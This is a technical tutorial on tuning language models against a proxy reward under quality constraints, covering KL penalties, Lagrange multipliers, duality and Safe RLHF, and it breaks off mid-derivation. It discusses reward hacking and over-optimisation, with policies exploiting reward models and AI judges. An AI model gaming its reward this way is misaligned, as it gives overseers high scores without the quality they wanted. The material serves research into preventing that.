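# Optimising a proxy reward under quality limits that vary from prompt to prompt

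## The problem: a stand-in reward and a limit on quality

Developers who tune a language model often want training to raise its score on some measure of what people like while keeping a second quantity, such as safety, factual quality or length, within a limit. This is constrained optimisation, which means maximising one function subject to a bound on another. With language models, the score is usually only an estimate of what people want, and it tends to become less reliable the harder training pushes on it. The right limit can also differ from one prompt (the text a user submits) to the next, because a level of quality that nearly any answer to an easy request reaches may be impossible for any answer to a hard one.

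### Training against a learned reward

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The model is called a *policy*, written π(y|x), and it produces an answer by sampling from this distribution. Tuning shifts probability from some answers to others.

The usual recipe has three stages, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches much as OpenAI used them for InstructGPT, a tuned version of its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the original run. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. From such rankings, on some 33,000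 prompts, the team trained a *reward model*: a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt and an answer. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. A gap of 2 thus amounts to a prediction that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Comparisons have a practical advantage over marks out of ten: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number.

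The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy samples an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it without a person needing to read it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers today rarely run the three stages only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

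The reward r can also come from another language model acting as judge, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) writes training on human preferences and training on checkable answers as the same objective, changing only the source of r.

### The KL penalty

That objective has a second term. Let π_ref be the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this training step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the new policy has moved from it on a prompt:

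KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the weight β > 0 sets the cost of moving away. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the term. It preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks it also did part of the job outright, since labellers judged only style and the team relied on the KL term for coherence. Ouyang and colleagues added theirs "to mitigate overoptimization", of which more below.

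With the penalty in place, the best policy for each prompt has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for r, which gives r = β log( π_opt/π_ref ) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. What remains is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

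So the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, however high its reward. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Because of this collapse, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the KL term a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. Actual training only approximates the formula. In a test task where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found that the trained policy was still significantly short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

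Some recent methods for training on checkable answers omit the penalty to allow larger shifts in behaviour. But the mathematics of quality limits is much simpler when β is above zero, because each prompt then has a single best policy that we can write down.

### Why the reward is a proxy

The number r(x,y) is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that training maximises in place of what people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a true objective that nobody observes and calls the difference between it and the score the proxy gap. It attributes the gap to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, which can give very different answers the same score. Scores from AI judges also carry over the judges' blind spots, and a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

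Human labels can also be a poor measure of quality. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues copied most of their sentences straight from the source, including 98% of them on news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 84% of comparisons on news and 96% on Reddit posts. The team concluded that some labellers had, roughly, been checking whether sentences were copied, since this is a fast way to check that they are accurate. The reward model fitted the labels well, but the labels measured something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

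*Over-optimisation* is training past the point at which a higher proxy reward goes with worse true results. Noise in the proxy does not necessarily cause this. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then means choosing partly for lucky noise, so the true score still rises, but only by a fraction Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but point out that it does not fully explain their experiments, in which the true score (measured by a large "gold" reward model standing in for people) rose and then fell. The usual explanation, which Wang and colleagues also give, is that strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare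 in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score.

The KL penalty helps here only indirectly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a KL budget as the consensus remedy for over-optimisation and argue that its size should depend on how much comparison data the proxy is based on. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more critical, arguing that staying close to the reference policy limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy. A heavier penalty may not help either. When *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied the KL weight from zero to 0.1, evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar exploitation of the training judge at every setting. KL measures how far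 the policy has moved, and even a small move can be harmful. If developers can measure the harm they fear, even roughly, it makes sense to limit that measurement directly.

### A limit on a second quantity

Call the second measurement q(x,y) the *secondary metric*. It is a quantity that training keeps within a limit and does not try to maximise. It might be a safety score, a factuality check or a word count. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, for instance, train a search component to favour short passages, which are cheaper to process, on condition that the relevant passage outscores every irrelevant one by a set margin. Below, q stands for quality and its limit is a floor, b. A ceiling on a cost fits the same mould after a change of sign: "at most 300 words" is the same demand as "minus the word count is at least −300". The problem becomes

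maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ q(x,y) ] ≥ b.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) formulate language model tuning this way, with a threshold for each secondary reward.

A more common shortcut is to drop the limit and maximise r + w·q for some fixed weight w. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that if the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), then for any limit there is generally a weight that leads to the same solution. The problem above is convex as long as we can choose any probability distribution over answers. The right weight is then the Lagrange multiplier, which we derive in the next section.

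Nobody knows this weight beforehand. It sets the rate at which reward trades against quality, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of quality. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and the search for the right weight took seven complete training runs. They also argue that a floor makes for better accountability, which seems right to me, because lowering a floor from 0.8 to 0.7 is a visible concession, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

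If a problem is not convex, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same solution as the limit. For example, minimising cos(x) for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5, gives x = 30°. If a penalty c·sin(x) replaces the limit, the minimum is at 90° for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0° for any c above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos(x) higher than necessary. No value of c leads to 30°. A neural network's objective is not guaranteed to be convex in its parameters, so the same failure can occur there. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may be the better choice when quality is one preference among several and no particular level is required.

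A limit also needs a scope, and three are in use. An average limit requires the mean of q over all prompts and answers to reach b. A per-prompt limit requires the expected value of q on each prompt x to reach that prompt's own floor, b(x). A per-response limit requires every answer the policy can give to meet the floor. Hounie and colleagues observe that constrained methods for language models have mostly used an average limit, which a policy can satisfy while failing badly on unusual or difficult prompts.

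### An example with two prompts

A toy case that can be worked out by hand shows the difference. There are two prompts, A and B, which appear equally often. Each has a plain answer and a showy one, and the quality of these answers depends on the prompt. The reward model gives the showy answer r = 2 and the plain answer r = 0. The reference policy picks each answer half the time, and β = 1.

| Prompt | Quality of plain answer | Quality of showy answer | Expected quality, reference policy | Expected quality, trained without a limit |
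|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.850 | 0.812 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.172 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.492 |

The last column follows from the formula for π_opt. The showy answer gets weight 0.5·e² = 3.695 and the plain one 0.5·e⁰ = 0.5, so the showy answer's probability is 3.695/4.195 = 0.881. This equals the rate at which the reward model predicts labellers would prefer it, because β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. The probability is the same on both prompts because the formula depends on the reward and the reference policy, not on quality. Expected quality is therefore 0.119 × 0.9 + 0.881 × 0.8 = 0.812 on A and 0.119 × 0.7 + 0.881 × 0.1 = 0.172 on B.

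Training has raised the expected proxy reward from 1 to 1.762, with a KL of 0.328 on each prompt. Quality has barely changed on prompt A but has fallen by more than half on prompt B, so the average quality of 0.492 is not representative of either prompt.

Adding quality to the reward at weight 1 hardly helps. The showy answer's advantage on B shrinks from 2 to 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, its probability falls to 0.802, and quality on B rises only to 0.219. A weight of 5 raises quality on B to 0.539, but someone who needed 0.5 would have to find the right weight by trial or solve for it. Setting the same quality floor for both prompts would not work either. For example, no policy can reach 0.75 on B, although every policy does on A.

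## The Lagrange multiplier as the price of a limit

Lagrange multipliers turn the search for the right weight into a calculation. In the simplest case, there is a single limit on average quality. The task is then to maximise J(π), the expected reward minus the KL penalty, while keeping E[ q(x,y) ] ≥ b.

### From a floor to a modified reward

Add the limit to the objective at some rate λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

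L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ( E[ q(x,y) ] − b )

A policy whose average quality is 0.1 below the floor loses 0.1λ, and one that exceeds the floor by 0.1 gains the same amount. Once λ is fixed there is no limit left to enforce, and collecting terms gives

L(π, λ) = E[ r(x,y) + λq(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λb.

Apart from the constant at the end, this is the usual KL-penalised objective with r + λq in place of r. The formula for the best policy therefore carries over:

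π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) + λq(x,y))/β ) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp( (r + λq)/β ) over answers from the reference policy.

The floor b does not appear in this formula because the term −λb is the same for every policy and so cannot favour one over another. Subtracting b from the quality inside the exponential would change nothing, because it would multiply every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(−λb/β), which dividing by Z_λ(x) would cancel. The floor matters only because it determines which λ to use. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves b out of the reward used to train the model.

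Any amount added to the quality of all answers to a prompt cancels in the same way. This matters when the quality score comes from a model trained on comparisons, because its zero point is then as arbitrary as a reward model's, and a floor of 0.6 has no definite meaning until the zero point is set. Huang and colleagues avoid this by requiring a set improvement over the reference policy. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use an absolute floor in their analysis and note that it needs a calibrated scale.

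Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), the quality term reweights the policy that reward training alone would produce. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to train in two steps. The model is tuned for reward first, and the result is then tuned for safety with a KL weight of β/λ.

In the two-prompt example, suppose average quality must reach 0.6, which requires a multiplier of about 3.16. Training on reward alone gives the showy answer odds of 7.39 to 1 on both prompts. On A, where the showy answer is 0.1 worse in quality, the multiplier scales those odds by exp(−0.1 × 3.16) = 0.73. On B, where it is 0.6 worse, the factor is exp(−0.6 × 3.16) = 0.15. The showy answer's probability is then 0.843 on A and 0.526 on B.

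### The dual function

To find the multiplier, define the *dual function* as the largest value the Lagrangian can take at a given λ:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ) = β E[ log Z_λ(x) ] − λb

where the expectation on the right is over prompts.

For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on J(π) for every policy π that meets the floor. Such a policy has E[q] − b ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least J(π), and D(λ) is at least as large as its Lagrangian. The *dual problem* is to find the lowest of these bounds by minimising D(λ) over λ ≥ 0. Its only unknown is λ, whereas the original problem has an unknown probability for every possible answer to every prompt.

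For the two-prompt example with a floor of 0.6, the numbers are as follows.

| λ | Showy answer on A | Showy answer on B | Average quality | Expected reward | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.492 | 1.762 | 1.434 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.802 | 0.516 | 1.672 | 1.337 |
| 3.159 | 0.843 | 0.526 | 0.600 | 1.370 | 1.239 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.269 | 0.678 | 1.087 | 1.314 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 1.973 |

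D(λ) is lowest where average quality equals the floor b. Its slope at λ is E[q] − b, the expected quality under π_λ minus the floor, and this is zero at the minimum. Changing λ slightly also changes the best policy, but π_λ already maximises the Lagrangian, so the small shift in policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian, and only the direct effect of λ contributes to the slope.

This also proves that the policy is optimal. With E[q] = b, the second term of the Lagrangian vanishes, so J(π_λ) = L(π_λ, λ) = D(λ). Since D(λ) is an upper bound on J for every policy that meets the floor, none of them can have a higher J than π_λ. In the example, an expected reward of 1.370 minus a KL penalty of 0.130 gives J = 1.239, which matches D.

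If the floor were 0.47, the policy trained without any limit would already comply, with an average of 0.492. The slope of D at zero would be positive and the minimum over λ ≥ 0 would be at λ = 0. The two cases together give the condition of *complementary slackness*:

λ( E[q] − b ) = 0

At the optimum, either the multiplier is zero or quality exactly meets its limit. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, add this condition to an earlier version of the method that had required every limit to hold with equality. They also show that the optimal policy and multiplier form a saddle point of the Lagrangian L, meaning that the policy maximises L given the multiplier and the multiplier minimises L given the policy.

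### The multiplier as a price

Let V(b) be the best value of J that a policy can reach when the floor is b. A small change in b also changes the policy and the multiplier, but by the same argument about slopes, only the explicit term −λb matters to first order. The slope of V is therefore −λ, so the multiplier λ is the gain in J per unit the floor is lowered.

In the example, lowering the floor from 0.60 to 0.59 should raise J by about 0.01 × 3.16 = 0.0316. The actual gain is slightly smaller, 0.0305, because the multiplier falls to 2.94 as the floor drops. J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The expected reward rises by 0.036, but the penalty also rises by 0.005 because the policy moves further from the reference policy.

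Economists call such a multiplier a shadow value. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, an economics note, confirms this interpretation for a single maximiser but shows that it fails when several agents respond to each other strategically. Training one policy against fixed scores involves a single maximiser, so the interpretation holds. However, λ depends on the units of quality. Reporting quality out of 100 instead of out of 1 divides λ by 100, so multipliers on two metrics are comparable only if the metrics' scales are.

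Each λ in the table is also the price of a quality floor set at the average quality that λ produces. The price is zero up to a floor of 0.492, then rises to 1 at 0.516, 3.16 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.758. It becomes extremely high near the top of the range, because the policy must almost stop giving the showy answer on A too, where removing it improves quality very little.

### Slater's condition

No policy in the example can average more than 0.8, and only the policy that always gives the plain answer reaches that average. A floor of exactly 0.8 is therefore feasible, but no policy can exceed it. With this floor, D(λ) keeps falling towards −0.693 as λ grows but doesn't reach it at any finite λ. That limit equals J for the always-plain policy, so the bounds still converge to the correct value. With a floor of 0.81, which no policy can meet, D(λ) falls without bound.

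*Slater's condition* excludes both cases by requiring some policy to exceed the floor by a positive margin. Wachi and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy for safety, because a policy that ignores usefulness can refuse whatever looks dangerous. But refusals don't help meet a floor on factual quality, so there the condition holds only if the model can produce good enough answers.

The margin also limits how large the multiplier can be. Suppose a known policy π_0 exceeds the floor by ρ. Then D(λ) ≥ J(π_0) + λρ for every λ, while the smallest value of D is no larger than D(0). At the optimal multiplier, both statements together give

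λ ≤ ( D(0) − J(π_0) ) / ρ

as Latham and Moharrami use it. For the floor of 0.6, the always-plain policy has a margin of 0.2 and J = −0.693, so λ cannot exceed (1.434 + 0.693)/0.2 = 10.6. This is more than three times the true value, but it gives a search a finite range. The bound grows as the margin shrinks, so a floor that policies can barely meet may have an enormous price.

### Why there is no duality gap

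The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound D(λ) and the best J that a policy can achieve within the limit. It is zero here because the problem is convex over distributions. If we average two policies' answer probabilities on every prompt, the mixture's expected reward and quality are the averages of theirs, and its KL penalty is at most the average of theirs. Its J is therefore at least the average of their J values.

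It follows that V(b) is concave, meaning the curve has no dents. Wherever the floor b can be met with room to spare, some straight line of slope −λ touches the curve at b and never falls below it. If the curve had a dent, no such line could touch it there, and floors in that range would have a duality gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about an agent that takes a sequence of actions. The agent's expected total reward is not a concave function of its policy, because early actions influence which situations it meets later, so averaging policies no longer works. The proof instead describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of situation and action, discounting later visits. Expected total reward is linear in these frequencies, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex, so the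 duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The simpler argument is enough for a language model that answers one prompt, because the whole answer counts as a single action.

Even with every policy available, the gap can reappear when an agent must perform well under a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

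### Computing the multiplier

The slope of D suggests a simple update. If the current policy falls short of the floor, raise λ, and if it has quality to spare, lower it:

λ_new = max( 0, λ − η( E[q] − b ) )

where E[q] is taken under π_λ and η > 0 is the step size. Resetting negative values to zero is called projection, and it matters. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for omitting it, since the method may then solve a different problem. With a floor of 0.47 in the example, an update without projection would push λ down to about −1.6 and reward the policy for poor answers until average quality fell from 0.492 to exactly 0.47.

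The right step size depends on the curvature of D. Its second derivative is

D″(λ) = (1/β) E[ Var( q(x,y) ) ]

where the variance is over the answers that π_λ gives to one prompt and the expectation is over prompts. With several limits, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. A variance is never negative, so D is convex. If all the answers a policy gives to a prompt are equally good, changing λ slightly has no effect there, because the policy has nothing better to shift towards. A small β makes the policy respond more sharply to any change in λ.

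At the optimum in the example, the curvature is 0.0455, almost all of it from prompt B. With a step size of 1, each update would remove less than 5% of the remaining error. Latham and Moharrami derive a safe but much larger step from the range of quality on each prompt, because the curvature can never exceed

(1/4β) E[ (best quality − worst quality)² ]

This is 0.046 in the example, so the step size can be 1/0.046, or about 21.6. Three updates from λ = 0 give 2.34, 3.12 and 3.159.

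Latham and Moharrami also ran the calculation on about 74,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset. As in the toy example, their policy divided its probability between the two given answers to each prompt, so they did not need to train a language model. They maximised a safety score and set the floor on average helpfulness at 70% of the way from the reference policy's value to the best achievable value. After 1,000 updates, average helpfulness on the training data was 0.0006 below the floor, compared with 0.239 at the start, and it met the floor on about 7,000 test examples. Both scores came from reward models they had fitted, so the experiment tests the optimisation, not the quality of the answers. The simplest step size from their theory was very cautious because it allows for the worst-case variance in helpfulness, and the actual variance can be far lower. They used a rule of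 thumb to choose larger steps, without a guarantee of convergence.

### Whether a fixed weight would do as well

*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) shows that whatever weight λ one chooses, the result solves the constrained problem for some limit. This partly supports the view that setting a limit is unnecessary if the solution is just a policy trained on r + λq.

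The proof is short. Let π_w be a policy that maximises J(π) + w E[q] for some weight w ≥ 0, and let Q be its expected quality. Any other policy π has

J(π) ≤ J(π_w) + w( Q − E[q] )

where E[q] is taken under π. If π has quality of at least Q, the last term is zero or negative, so J(π) ≤ J(π_w). No policy with that much quality does better. A weight of 1 in the example therefore gives the best policy for a floor of 0.516, and a weight of 5 the best one for 0.678.

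This argument does not require convexity, or even a continuous set of choices. It also holds for neural networks, as long as training finds the best network for the given weight. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he conceded that it might not find one for every problem.

*Letters to the Editor* (1965), a reply in the journal *Operations Research*, rejected the term. It argued that in simple cases with a non-convex objective, each weighted problem is easy to solve but there is no apparent way to combine the results into even a reasonable approximation. The two positions are compatible because Everett's guarantee covers the limits that some weight reaches, while the reply concerns limits that no weight reaches, as in the earlier cosine example. For yes-or-no allocation problems, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*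 shows that multipliers can reach exactly those optimal solutions that lie at the corners of the convex region defined by the linear constraints.

With the KL penalty and free choice of distributions, no floor that can be exceeded falls into such a hole. The remaining objection is practical. Paternain and colleagues note that weights and floors give the same set of best trade-offs, but that no simple rule relates the two. In the example, the first unit of weight raises average quality by 0.024, and the next 2.16 units raise it by 0.084.

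The weight needed to reach a given average quality also depends on everything else in the problem. Suppose a new reward model gives the showy answer a score of 4 instead of 2. A developer who kept the old weight of 3.16 would see average quality drop to 0.484, below even what the old reward model produced with no limit. Restoring it to 0.6 would take a weight of 6.63. A developer who had specified the floor instead would get the new multiplier by solving the dual problem again, without having to notice the change in scale.

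Developers can estimate the right weight before training, because D(λ) depends only on averages over the reference policy's answers, which they can sample beforehand. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated multipliers for eight safety requirements, and then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the resulting weights. The predicted safety improvements matched those of the trained models well, as scored by the same safety model that had defined the requirements.

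For reasonably large safety margins, the estimate stabilised at around 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, it tended to be too high, particularly for strict requirements. This is probably because a small sample seldom includes the safest answers, so the requirement looks harder to meet than it is. Calculating the weight in advance should therefore work best when the policy does not need to move far from its starting point.

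### When the right multiplier does not give the right policy

Each λ has a single optimal policy only because of the KL penalty. If β is zero in the two-prompt example, the optimal policy gives whichever answer has the higher r + λq. As λ rises, that answer switches from showy to plain at λ = 3.33 on prompt B and at λ = 20 on prompt A. Average quality therefore jumps from 0.45 to 0.75 as λ passes 3.33, skipping the floor of 0.6.

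The best policy for that floor always gives the showy answer on A and chooses between the two answers on B with equal probability, for an expected reward of 1.5. The minimum of the dual function is also 1.5, at λ = 3.33, so the duality gap is zero and the multiplier is correct. But at that multiplier the two answers on B tie, so every mixture of them maximises the Lagrangian, and the multiplier alone does not determine which mixture to use.

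Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure in a task with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. The agent can solve the task by choosing at random between its two available moves, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place. No fixed set of weights reliably leads to this policy. If one site has a higher weight than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the site with the lower weight. If both have the same weight as the base, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

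Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts. The agent then switches between policies, none of which needs to be optimal, and its long-run averages meet the limits. Its average reward is within a margin of the optimum, and this margin shrinks as the step size is reduced.

A positive β avoids the tie, but a very small β makes the policy highly sensitive to errors in λ. In the two-prompt example, raising λ by 0.1 from its optimal value changes average quality by about 0.044 when β = 0.1, compared with 0.005 when β = 1.

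The result also needs randomness in another way. Suppose that β is zero and the policy must always give the same answer to the same prompt. With a floor of 0.6, its best choice is the showy answer on A and the plain answer on B, for a reward of 1. The lowest dual bound is still 1.5, so there is now a gap of 0.5. Brooks and Geoffrion observed that allowing randomised choices turns a problem with finitely many options into a linear program, and that where randomising is acceptable, the problem should have been written that way from the start.

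A language model randomises when it samples its answers, but developers can also run it so that it always returns the most probable one. In the example with β = 1 and λ = 3.16, the model would then give the showy answer on both prompts, because that answer's probabilities, 0.843 and 0.526, are both above one half. Average quality would fall to 0.45, even though the trained policy meets the floor of 0.6 when it samples.

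Finally, the convexity argument does not carry over to a network's parameters, which are all that training can change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, assume that the network can imitate any policy to within an error ν, both in its probabilities and in its KL from the reference policy. If some network also exceeds the floor by enough, then the duality gap for networks is at most

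( M + β + Mλ_ν ) ν

where M is the largest size that the reward, or the difference between quality and the floor, can take, and λ_ν is the multiplier for a slightly stricter floor. For the two-prompt example with ν = 0.01, this comes to about 0.10, against an optimal J of 1.239. The bound grows with the multiplier, so expensive limits are also those for which imperfect imitation can matter most.

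Paternain and colleagues had derived a similar bound for agents and tested the effect in a small simulated world, where an agent had to reach a goal and, with 99% probability, avoid an unsafe bridge. The gap nearly vanished when they computed the best policy exactly at each step. It widened when they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring positions as one, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

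Zhang and colleagues argue that ν should be small for large language models because such models have so many parameters. This is plausible, but it is an assumption and does not give a value for ν. Even a small gap does not guarantee that the multiplier calculated over distributions suits the network, because their bound on the distance between the two multipliers shrinks only with the square root of ν. Reducing ν by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10. These results also assume that training finds the best network for each multiplier or, in the analysis by Paternain and colleagues, one whose Lagrangian falls short of the best by no more than a fixed amount.

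## Training a language model while the multiplier moves

The dual method updates λ using the average quality of the best policy for the current λ. In the two-prompt example, a formula gives that policy. With a language model, developers would have to do a full training run for each value of λ they tried. Most constrained training avoids this by alternating between a few updates to the network and one update to the multiplier.

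### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for much of the later work, applied this scheme to helpfulness and harm. Annotators compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer, for example, is rated the more helpful of a pair but also the more harmful. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. The team used the two sets of comparisons to train a reward model r and a separate cost model c, whose zero point marks the border between safe and unsafe answers.

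They first wrote the limit as a per-response one, with a cost of at most zero for every answer. Finding this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a ceiling on average cost. Training then alternates between two steps. A PPO step moves the policy towards a higher value of

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − β log( π/π_ref )

and a second step updates the multiplier:

log λ_new = log λ + αλ( average cost − ceiling )

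where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches.

Dividing the combined score by 1 + λ keeps it from growing as the multiplier λ rises. The KL term is not divided, so its weight relative to the reward is β(1 + λ), and a rising multiplier also pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive but makes a small multiplier slow to change. With the first round's α of 0.01, an average cost one unit above the ceiling raises a multiplier of 4 by about 4% per update, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.1%.

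Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and annotations, trained new reward and cost models, and tuned the policy with the previous round's model as the reference. From the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the latest model. They also lowered the ceiling on average cost from 0 to −3.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs. In Elo ratings calculated from these comparisons, the third-round model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

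These gains reflect new data, new prompts and new reward models as well as the moving multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than Safe RLHF did. Everett's argument implies that no policy can beat a fully optimised fixed-weight policy at the same level of quality. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from something outside that argument, such as incomplete training, a different distance from the reference policy, or the difference between the training scores and the win rates used in the comparison.

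For every method, the team also evaluated models from different training steps, looking for one that was sufficiently trained but not yet over-optimised, rather than simply taking the last model of each run. Later researchers have reused Safe RLHF's data and its reward and cost models, but have criticised the training procedure as unstable and lacking guarantees.

### Why the updates oscillate

While quality is below the floor, the multiplier keeps rising. By the time quality reaches the floor, the multiplier may be too high, because the policy has not finished responding to earlier increases. Quality then overshoots the floor and the multiplier falls, but the same lag can make it fall too far.

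Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a function that has no curvature. In its simplest form, one player chooses x to maximise the product xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size s at the same time, the updates are

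x_new = x + sy,  y_new = y − sx

and squaring and adding them gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore takes the pair further from the solution, however small s is. If y instead responds to the updated x, the pair circles the solution for any s below 2 without approaching it.

The KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side, which damps the motion. Li and colleagues use a single prompt with two answers to show that this damping may not be enough. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time and is therefore the best policy, with a multiplier of 1 that cancels the first answer's advantage. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, standard training failed to settle at that policy and multiplier.

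A linear approximation near the solution shows why. If both updates use the previous values, the error changes on average by a factor of

√( 1 − αβ + αηV )

per step, where α is now the policy's step size, η is the multiplier's, and V is the variance of quality under the policy. The error shrinks only if ηV < β. In this example V = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so ηV is 0.126, more than twice β, and the error grows by about 2.3% per step. Reducing η below 0.24 would stop the growth, although the multiplier would then take longer to find its level. With no KL penalty there is no damping at all.

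The order of the updates matters too. If each multiplier step used the quality of the policy just updated, the factor here would be √(1 − αβ) = 0.985, and the error would slowly shrink. But measuring quality precisely after every policy step takes many sampled answers. Safe RLHF's moving average makes the estimate less noisy but delays it, since the average includes costs from older policies.

### What a guarantee about the average covers

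Even when training oscillates, the average over all the policies it passes through can be good. For the limit itself this follows from the multiplier update. Resetting negative values to zero can only raise λ, so each update satisfies

λ_new ≥ λ + η( b − E[q] ).

Adding these inequalities over K updates and dividing by ηK gives

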